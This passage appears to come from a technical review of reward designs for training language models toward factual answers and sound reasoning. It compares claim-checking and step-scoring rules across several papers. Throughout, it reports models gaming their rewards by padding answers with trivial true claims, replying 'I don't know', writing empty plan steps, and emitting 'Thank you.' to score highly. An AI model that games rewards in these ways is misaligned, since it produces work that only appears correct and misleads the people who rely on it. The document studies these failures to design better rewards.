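The team saw the VeriScore-trained model exploit its reward by adding irrelevant facts and by replacing details with general statements that were trivially true. When they tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict, the model again wrote correct but less relevant statements. This suggests that the problem comes from rewarding a share of claims, regardless of how each claim is judged.

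A model can also exploit a binary reward by saying very little. "I don't know" gets full marks, and after training the model gave that kind of reply to 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about obscure facts. Training normally includes a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, and when the team set it too low, the answers became short and uninformative. An invented detail also passes if no retrieved page mentions it, because nothing contradicts it. The binary reward's advantage may not be general, since Luo and colleagues found the two rewards almost equal on Llama-3.1-8B (68.1 for binary and 68.0 for VeriScore).

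### Rewarding what the model already knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Baidu, starts from the facts that a model can already produce. Before training, the model answers each question eight times, and the researchers extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for that question.

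During training, the reward depends on how much of the checklist an answer covers and how often it contradicts an item. A small model, trained on the verified claims, also estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. Scoring an answer doesn't need a search engine and takes about 2 seconds on the team's system, compared with 11 for VeriScore.

Training with only the checklist part of the reward raised Qwen2.5-14B's FActScore from 46.8% to 48.8%. Training with only the truth estimate raised it to 69.6%, but recall on a set of Wikipedia-based questions fell from 0.66 to 0.37. The combination the team chose scored 61.2% and kept recall at 0.68.

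A checklist discourages filler better than a count of supported claims does, because facts about immigration law wouldn't appear on a list about Leon Wildes. But the truth estimate still averages over all claims, so easy true statements would raise it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't teach a model anything new and might reinforce its existing mistakes. The Wikipedia check is meant to limit this reinforcement.

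### A padded proof

All the training runs described so far used questions that ask for facts. Some of Meta's questions call for technical explanations, such as how anti-reflective coatings work, but none of the runs rewarded proofs or programs claim by claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested maths and coding after training and found that scores barely moved under either reward, so the training did little damage to those skills. Any claim about what would happen if the same reward scored a chain of reasoning is an inference.

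Take an invented proof with ten steps, nine of them sound and one flawed, and suppose that a perfect verifier judges every step. Here is the first term of Meta's reward for three versions:

| Version | Sound steps (F) | All steps (T) | F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 9 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Flaw corrected | 10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Flaw left in, 20 true restatements added | 29 | 30 | 0.94 |

The padded proof is still invalid, yet it scores higher than the corrected one. Restating earlier lines is much easier than finding the flaw, so a model would probably learn to do that first. The judge's term could put the corrected proof ahead by adding 0.1 to its score, but only if the judge detects the flaw or penalises the padding. A binary reward would give the padded proof 0 if the verifier could recognise a bad step, but comparing the proof with web pages would rarely be enough for that.

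*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, calls this trick "redundancy-induced dilution". Its remedy is a program that groups claims with similar meanings, counts each group once, and then assigns it a weight. Grouping would undo the padding in the proof, because the 20 restatements would merge with the steps they repeat.

The weights look less useful. A claim's weight is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer, so a filler claim with its own sentence will match that sentence closely and get a high weight, even if it has little to do with the question. Twenty different true remarks about prime numbers would probably get past both parts.

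The closest experiment to the padded proof is in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A program can test every combination to find exactly which features decided the outcome, then score an explanation by whether it cites those and no others.

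The team then trained the model on a flawed reward that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize extra ones. By the end of training, this reward was 0.94, but the exact score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features when three had determined the decision. When the team trained the model on the exact score instead, that score rose to 0.87.

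In ten further runs with other models and settings, training on the flawed reward always led to a lower exact score than training on the exact reward. The difference varied in size and was clear in seven of the runs. The flawed reward ignored padding, whereas F/(T + 1) rewards it. A length limit might not have helped, because the explanations cited more features without getting unusually long.

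## Rewarding correct numbers and supported reasoning steps

The training runs in the last section rewarded statements of fact. Two other methods apply claim checks to harder content. One checks the numbers in an answer and combines the verdicts with an all-or-nothing rule. The other checks the sentences in a chain of reasoning and averages the verdicts.

An invented example makes them easier to compare. A medical paper reports that 30 of the 200 patients who took a drug had headaches, and that 10% of patients on a placebo did. The question is how many extra headaches the drug causes per 1,000 patients. A good answer has five steps:

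1. Of the 200 patients on the drug, 30 had headaches.
2. That is 15%.
3. On the placebo, 10% had headaches.
4. So the drug raised the rate by 5 percentage points.
5. So it causes 50 extra headaches per 1,000 patients.

### Asking for each number again

*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions from retrieved documents, using the same model in three roles. The Solver reads the documents and writes an answer. The Proposer turns each important number in that answer into a question, such as "What percentage of patients on the placebo had headaches?" The Checker answers these questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's answer, so it can't just repeat a plausible figure. It answers each question several times, and the most common response is used.

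The reward is 0 if every number matches and −1 otherwise. Training applies this reward to both the Solver's answer and the Checker's, so the model practices both roles without an answer key.

The science-trained version learned from 4,721 biomedical questions in BioASQ, with about nine documents each. A general version learned from 9,000 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often a larger model judged the answers consistent with the documents in two collections, RAGTruth and FaithBench:

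| Test | Original Llama | Science-trained | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 71.33% | 86.67% | 92.67% |
| RAGTruth, text written from data | 48.67% | 72.67% | 72.00% |
| RAGTruth, questions | 63.31% | 83.45% | 83.45% |
| FaithBench | 37.50% | 56.94% | 52.78% |
| Average | 55.20% | 74.93% | 75.23% |

These gains are large but probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues saved the model every 20 training steps and reported the version with the best average score on the test sets. The paper also gives two scores for the original model on text written from data, 48.67% in these results and 28.67% in a later table.

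A model can become more consistent with its documents by saying less, so accuracy on questions with a definite answer is a useful second measure. On three sets of such questions, the science-trained version's accuracy rose from 19.3% to 35.7%. But training the same Llama model with a general-purpose reward model and no claim checks raised accuracy to 44.7%, and adding MARCH to that training raised it to 49.6%. Much of the first gain may therefore come from the original model starting with such low accuracy.

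### An answer without numbers

An answer with no numbers meets the rule as written, as it does with FacTool's arithmetic check. For example, "The drug made headaches less common" would get 0, the highest possible reward, even though it is false.

The correct five-step answer could get a reward of −1 because the figures 15, 5 and 50 don't appear in the paper, and the Checker's instructions forbid it to "infer any information that is not explicitly mentioned". If it follows them literally, it will reply "Cannot answer" to three of the questions. MARCH therefore suits numbers that a model quotes rather than computes.

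The Proposer also has to reduce each answer to a bare number, without percentage signs or ranges, and there is no rounding rule like those in PCN. The unit, period and quantity are checked only if the Proposer puts them in the question. In one of the paper's examples, the Solver wrote that 52–59% of patients with a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe had hallucinations. The Proposer asked for the two ends of the range, and the Checker found 52 in one document and 59 in another. Both numbers matched, but they described different groups of patients, and the questions didn't mention the groups. No question covered the answer's opening statement, that the disease resists the standard drug levodopa, because that statement contains no number.

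Li and colleagues anticipated that the model might learn to say less. In an appendix, they report that the average number of questions fell during training in every set-up, and fell faster when training included the Checker. They then instructed the Proposer to write a minimum number of questions, for example three, which kept the number much steadier.

This is only a partial fix. The appendix reports how many questions the Proposer wrote, but not whether the answers stayed as informative. The Solver determines how many numbers an answer contains, but the new instruction applies to the Proposer. If an answer has no numbers, the Proposer can only ignore the instruction or invent questions. Three dates copied from the documents would also satisfy the instruction.

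### All-or-nothing or proportional

Li and colleagues compared the strict rule with a proportional penalty, which is minus the share of numbers that are wrong. After training on the general questions, the strict version averaged 61.25% over seven tests, and the proportional version averaged 55.46%.

Most of the difference comes from the three sets of questions with definite answers, where the strict version averaged 37.8% and the proportional one 28.3%. On the four tests of consistency with documents, which are closer to what the reward measures, the gap was only three points.

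Another result makes even the overall gap hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues changed the strict reward from 0 and −1 to 1 and 0, the science-trained version's average fell from 59.06% to 50.42%. The two rewards differ only by a constant, so they rank every answer identically and would produce the same training signal under the group comparison described in the first section.

MARCH uses a different algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward. Adding a constant to the reward can affect training while that network's predictions are still poor. Li and colleagues think the penalty corrects errors more forcefully. Whatever the reason, adding a constant changed the results more than switching from a proportional to a strict rule did, so the comparison is weak evidence that strictness itself helps.

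### Rewarding sentences that the evidence supports

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, check reasoning instead of numbers. Their method, FSPO, splits the model's reasoning into sentences and compares each one with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward is

R = A + (f₁ + … + f_N)/N

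where A is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and f₁ to f_N are the sentence scores. A correct answer with two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted gets 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1.25.

FSPO then adjusts the training signal for each sentence. Normally, training makes everything in an above-average answer more likely, including its mistakes. FSPO reverses the signal for contradicted sentences in above-average answers and for supported sentences in below-average ones. Neutral sentences keep the answer's overall signal.

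The training data contained 2,000 questions with evidence and about 8,000 maths problems. FSPO applied the sentence scores only to the questions with evidence. For the maths problems, the reward depended only on the final answer, so FSPO never checked the reasoning steps.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 65.2% | 89.5% | 77.5% | 86.2% |
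| MATH-500 (maths) | 35.7% | 75.5% | 33.1% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 38.2% | 58.4% | 26.4% | 41.1% |
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0% | 83.0% | 36.7% | 67.1% |
| HalluQA | 39.5% | 52.0% | 12.2% | 42.0% |

The table overstates the effect of the sentence scores because its results also include the effect of ordinary training on maths problems. On HaluEval-QA, the model must choose the correct one of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Llama's below-chance initial score of 36.7% suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form, and learning that form would account for part of its gain.

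FSPO did better on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA than two simpler versions, one trained on the final answer alone and one that used the average without the sentence-by-sentence adjustment. Its responses were about as long as those from answer-only training but had a higher factuality score, so there was no obvious padding. Results on HaluEval-QA were best with 2,000 evidence-based questions and worse with 4,000 or 8,000.

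### A valid inference that no document contains

FSPO's verifier determines how it would treat the five-step headache answer. Steps 1 and 3 repeat the paper. Steps 2 and 4 follow from it by arithmetic, so the evidence entails them, but a verifier that mostly compares wording might label them neutral. Step 5 follows only if the drug caused the difference and would do the same in other patients. If the passages don't state this, "neutral" is a reasonable label even if the inference is sound.

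A neutral verdict lowers the average. If steps 2, 4 and 5 are neutral, the answer gets 1 + 2/5 = 1.4. An answer that quotes the two facts and gives the correct result without working gets 1 + 2/2 = 2. Keeping the working and adding five more quotations from the paper would give 1 + 7/10 = 1.7. The reward therefore favours leaving out the inference, which is the part that most needs checking.

Li and Ng introduced the neutral label partly for connecting phrases and remarks such as "Wait", which probably explains why neutral sentences get no credit. The sentence-by-sentence adjustment reduces the problem, because a neutral sentence in a good answer still becomes more likely. The similar response lengths also suggest that the model didn't learn to leave out much of its working.

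The labels fit other kinds of reasoning less well. The supposition that opens the √2 proof would contradict the evidence and score −1. A step that follows validly from an earlier false one could also score −1, because FSPO doesn't separate inherited errors from original ones. Most maths problems would have no relevant passage, so every step would be neutral and the reward would depend only on whether the final answer is right.

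### Five steps under four rules

Many systems score reasoning steps with a process reward model, which is trained to estimate whether each step is correct. The system then has to turn those scores into one reward.

Suppose the model adds the two rates in step 4 of the headache problem instead of subtracting them. It gets 25 percentage points and concludes that the drug causes 250 extra headaches. The process reward model scores step 4 at 0.2 and every other step at 0.9, including step 5, which follows correctly from the wrong number. In this example, the all-or-nothing rule gives a reward of 1 if every step scores at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise.

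| Version of the answer | Average | Sum | Minimum | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.76 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mistake kept, ten easy steps added that score 1.0 each | 0.92 | 13.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Step 4 subtracts but gets 4 instead of 5, and scores 0.5 | 0.82 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All five steps correct | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Step 1 only | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Adding easy steps such as "15% is more than 10%" triples the sum. It also raises the average above the correct answer's, because easy steps score higher than difficult ones. The minimum and the all-or-nothing reward don't change.

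The minimum also reflects partial progress, rising from 0.2 to 0.5 when the model chooses the right operation but makes an arithmetic error. The all-or-nothing rule treats both attempts as failures. The two rules would be identical if the verifier gave only right-or-wrong verdicts.

The last row shows that under every rule except the sum, a single quotation from the paper receives as much reward as a complete solution. These rules therefore need a separate check that the model has answered the question.

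### Why adding up the scores invites extra steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen2 model on maths problems using two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one that summed the scores for each step. The model became less accurate than one rewarded only for a correct final answer, and its solutions grew longer.

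In one case, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." and "Solve.", which scored 0.98 and 0.93 although they contained no mathematics. It continued with single words and an emoji. These scored much lower, but every positive score increased the total, which reached 146.42.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies, and both stabilised training. The first subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can't raise the total. With a threshold of 0.8, the faulty step 4 in the headache problem would contribute −0.6 and every other step 0. The second uses the difference between neighbouring scores, so most of the terms cancel. Dividing by length was less reliable, because repeating a solution's last sentence often enough could still raise its score.

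### Taking the weakest step

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's credit is the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, sometimes with later ones discounted. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) presents PURE, a method that instead uses the lowest of those scores and gives no credit to steps after the worst one.

For the faulty headache answer, the two rules give:

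| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Summing step scores gives early steps more credit because more steps follow them, and it gives the wrong step more credit than the step after it. If credit is the minimum score instead, it never exceeds the highest possible score for a single step, however long the solution is.

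In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), where the weights add up to 1, and then sums the results. With T = 0.1, the setting in the main experiments, the five scores above give 0.203, close to the true minimum of 0.2.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human labels of individual steps and then used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 maths problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five sets of competition-level problems:

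| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, summed | about 30% after 80 updates |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Minimum, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates. The model learned to describe a plan without carrying it out, because planning steps scored well and calculations risked a low score. One answer to a trigonometry problem listed seven stages, ending with "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but included no calculations.

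Training with the minimum matched training on known answers without using any. On one test, combinations that included step scores needed about 30% of the updates to reach the same accuracy. The extra gain from mixing in known answers is less certain for this model because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 problems. Accuracy on that set was 82.5% with the mixture and 60% with either reward alone. On the other four sets, all three versions averaged between 45% and 46%. The mixture had a clearer lead on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

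Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. After about 270 updates, the step reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, and the same thing happened in every run that used step scores alone. The model learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. The process reward model scored each step without access to later steps, so it gave these replies high scores. The reported 49.3% comes from the best version of the model, which was saved before this happened.

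The model could also exploit the way the program split its text, which was to start a new step at each blank line. In one set-up, a faulty baseline penalised solutions with more steps, so the model stopped leaving blank lines and its whole solution counted as a single step. A claim extractor that splits an answer by its layout could be exploited in the same way. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also reports models exploiting step rewards by writing either many unnecessary steps or extremely few.

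### The minimum against the average

The most direct comparison of the two rules comes from medicine. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice exam questions without using the correct answers. A medical process reward model scored each step, and the runs differed only in how they combined the scores.

Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points over the original model with the minimum, while the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. With the average, the reward climbed close to its maximum of 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below where it started. Fan and colleagues also gave zero reward to any response without a readable answer, such as "Thank you."

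The average performs much better when it is used only to choose among finished solutions, which, unlike a model in training, can't adapt to the scoring rule. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the average slightly ahead of the minimum in such a test, but kept the minimum on the principle that a single error invalidates a proof.

Multiplying the scores, as *Mr.LHDR* does with its conclusions, creates a different incentive, to leave out steps. Five steps that score 0.9 each have a product of 0.59, and deleting one raises it to 0.66. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured the effect by deleting a step from one solution, rescoring it and returning it to a pool of 32. The deletion changed the chosen solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which corrects for length, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The difference had the same direction in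 all 14 combinations of scorer and test set. With one Qwen scorer and unaltered pools, however, the two rules chose almost the same number of correct answers (447 each out of 500 on GSM8K, and 372 against 369 on MATH-500). The incentive to leave out steps might therefore go unnoticed until someone used the product as a reward.

### When every attempt fails

Strict rules give less useful training feedback as answers get longer. Suppose each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right. An answer with 20 claims then has a 12% chance of being entirely correct, and a group of eight attempts has a 35% chance of containing no entirely correct answer. With 50 claims per answer, the chance of a group with no entirely correct answer rises to 96%. An all-or-nothing reward gives every attempt in such a group the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. *SEVA* (2026), which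 trains a model to check whether sources support claims, makes this argument for scoring the parts of an output separately.

The minimum partly avoids the problem because failed attempts can still have different scores. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) compromises differently, multiplying a score for useful steps by a penalty for each kind of low-value step. No penalty can reach zero, so one fault lowers the reward without reducing it to zero. *P2S* (2026) keeps the average but gives later steps more weight, so that a model can explore and correct itself early on. This would suit a solution with a false start, but it would penalize an uncorrected wrong assumption in the first line too lightly.

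The binary reward from the last section can also help, because it penalizes only contradictions, not true claims that the search missed. Chen and colleagues also found it two to four times as fast as their VeriScore set-up. In the headache problem, though, the verifier would have to work out the answer itself to detect that the claim of 250 extra headaches contradicts the paper, because the figure isn't in the paper.
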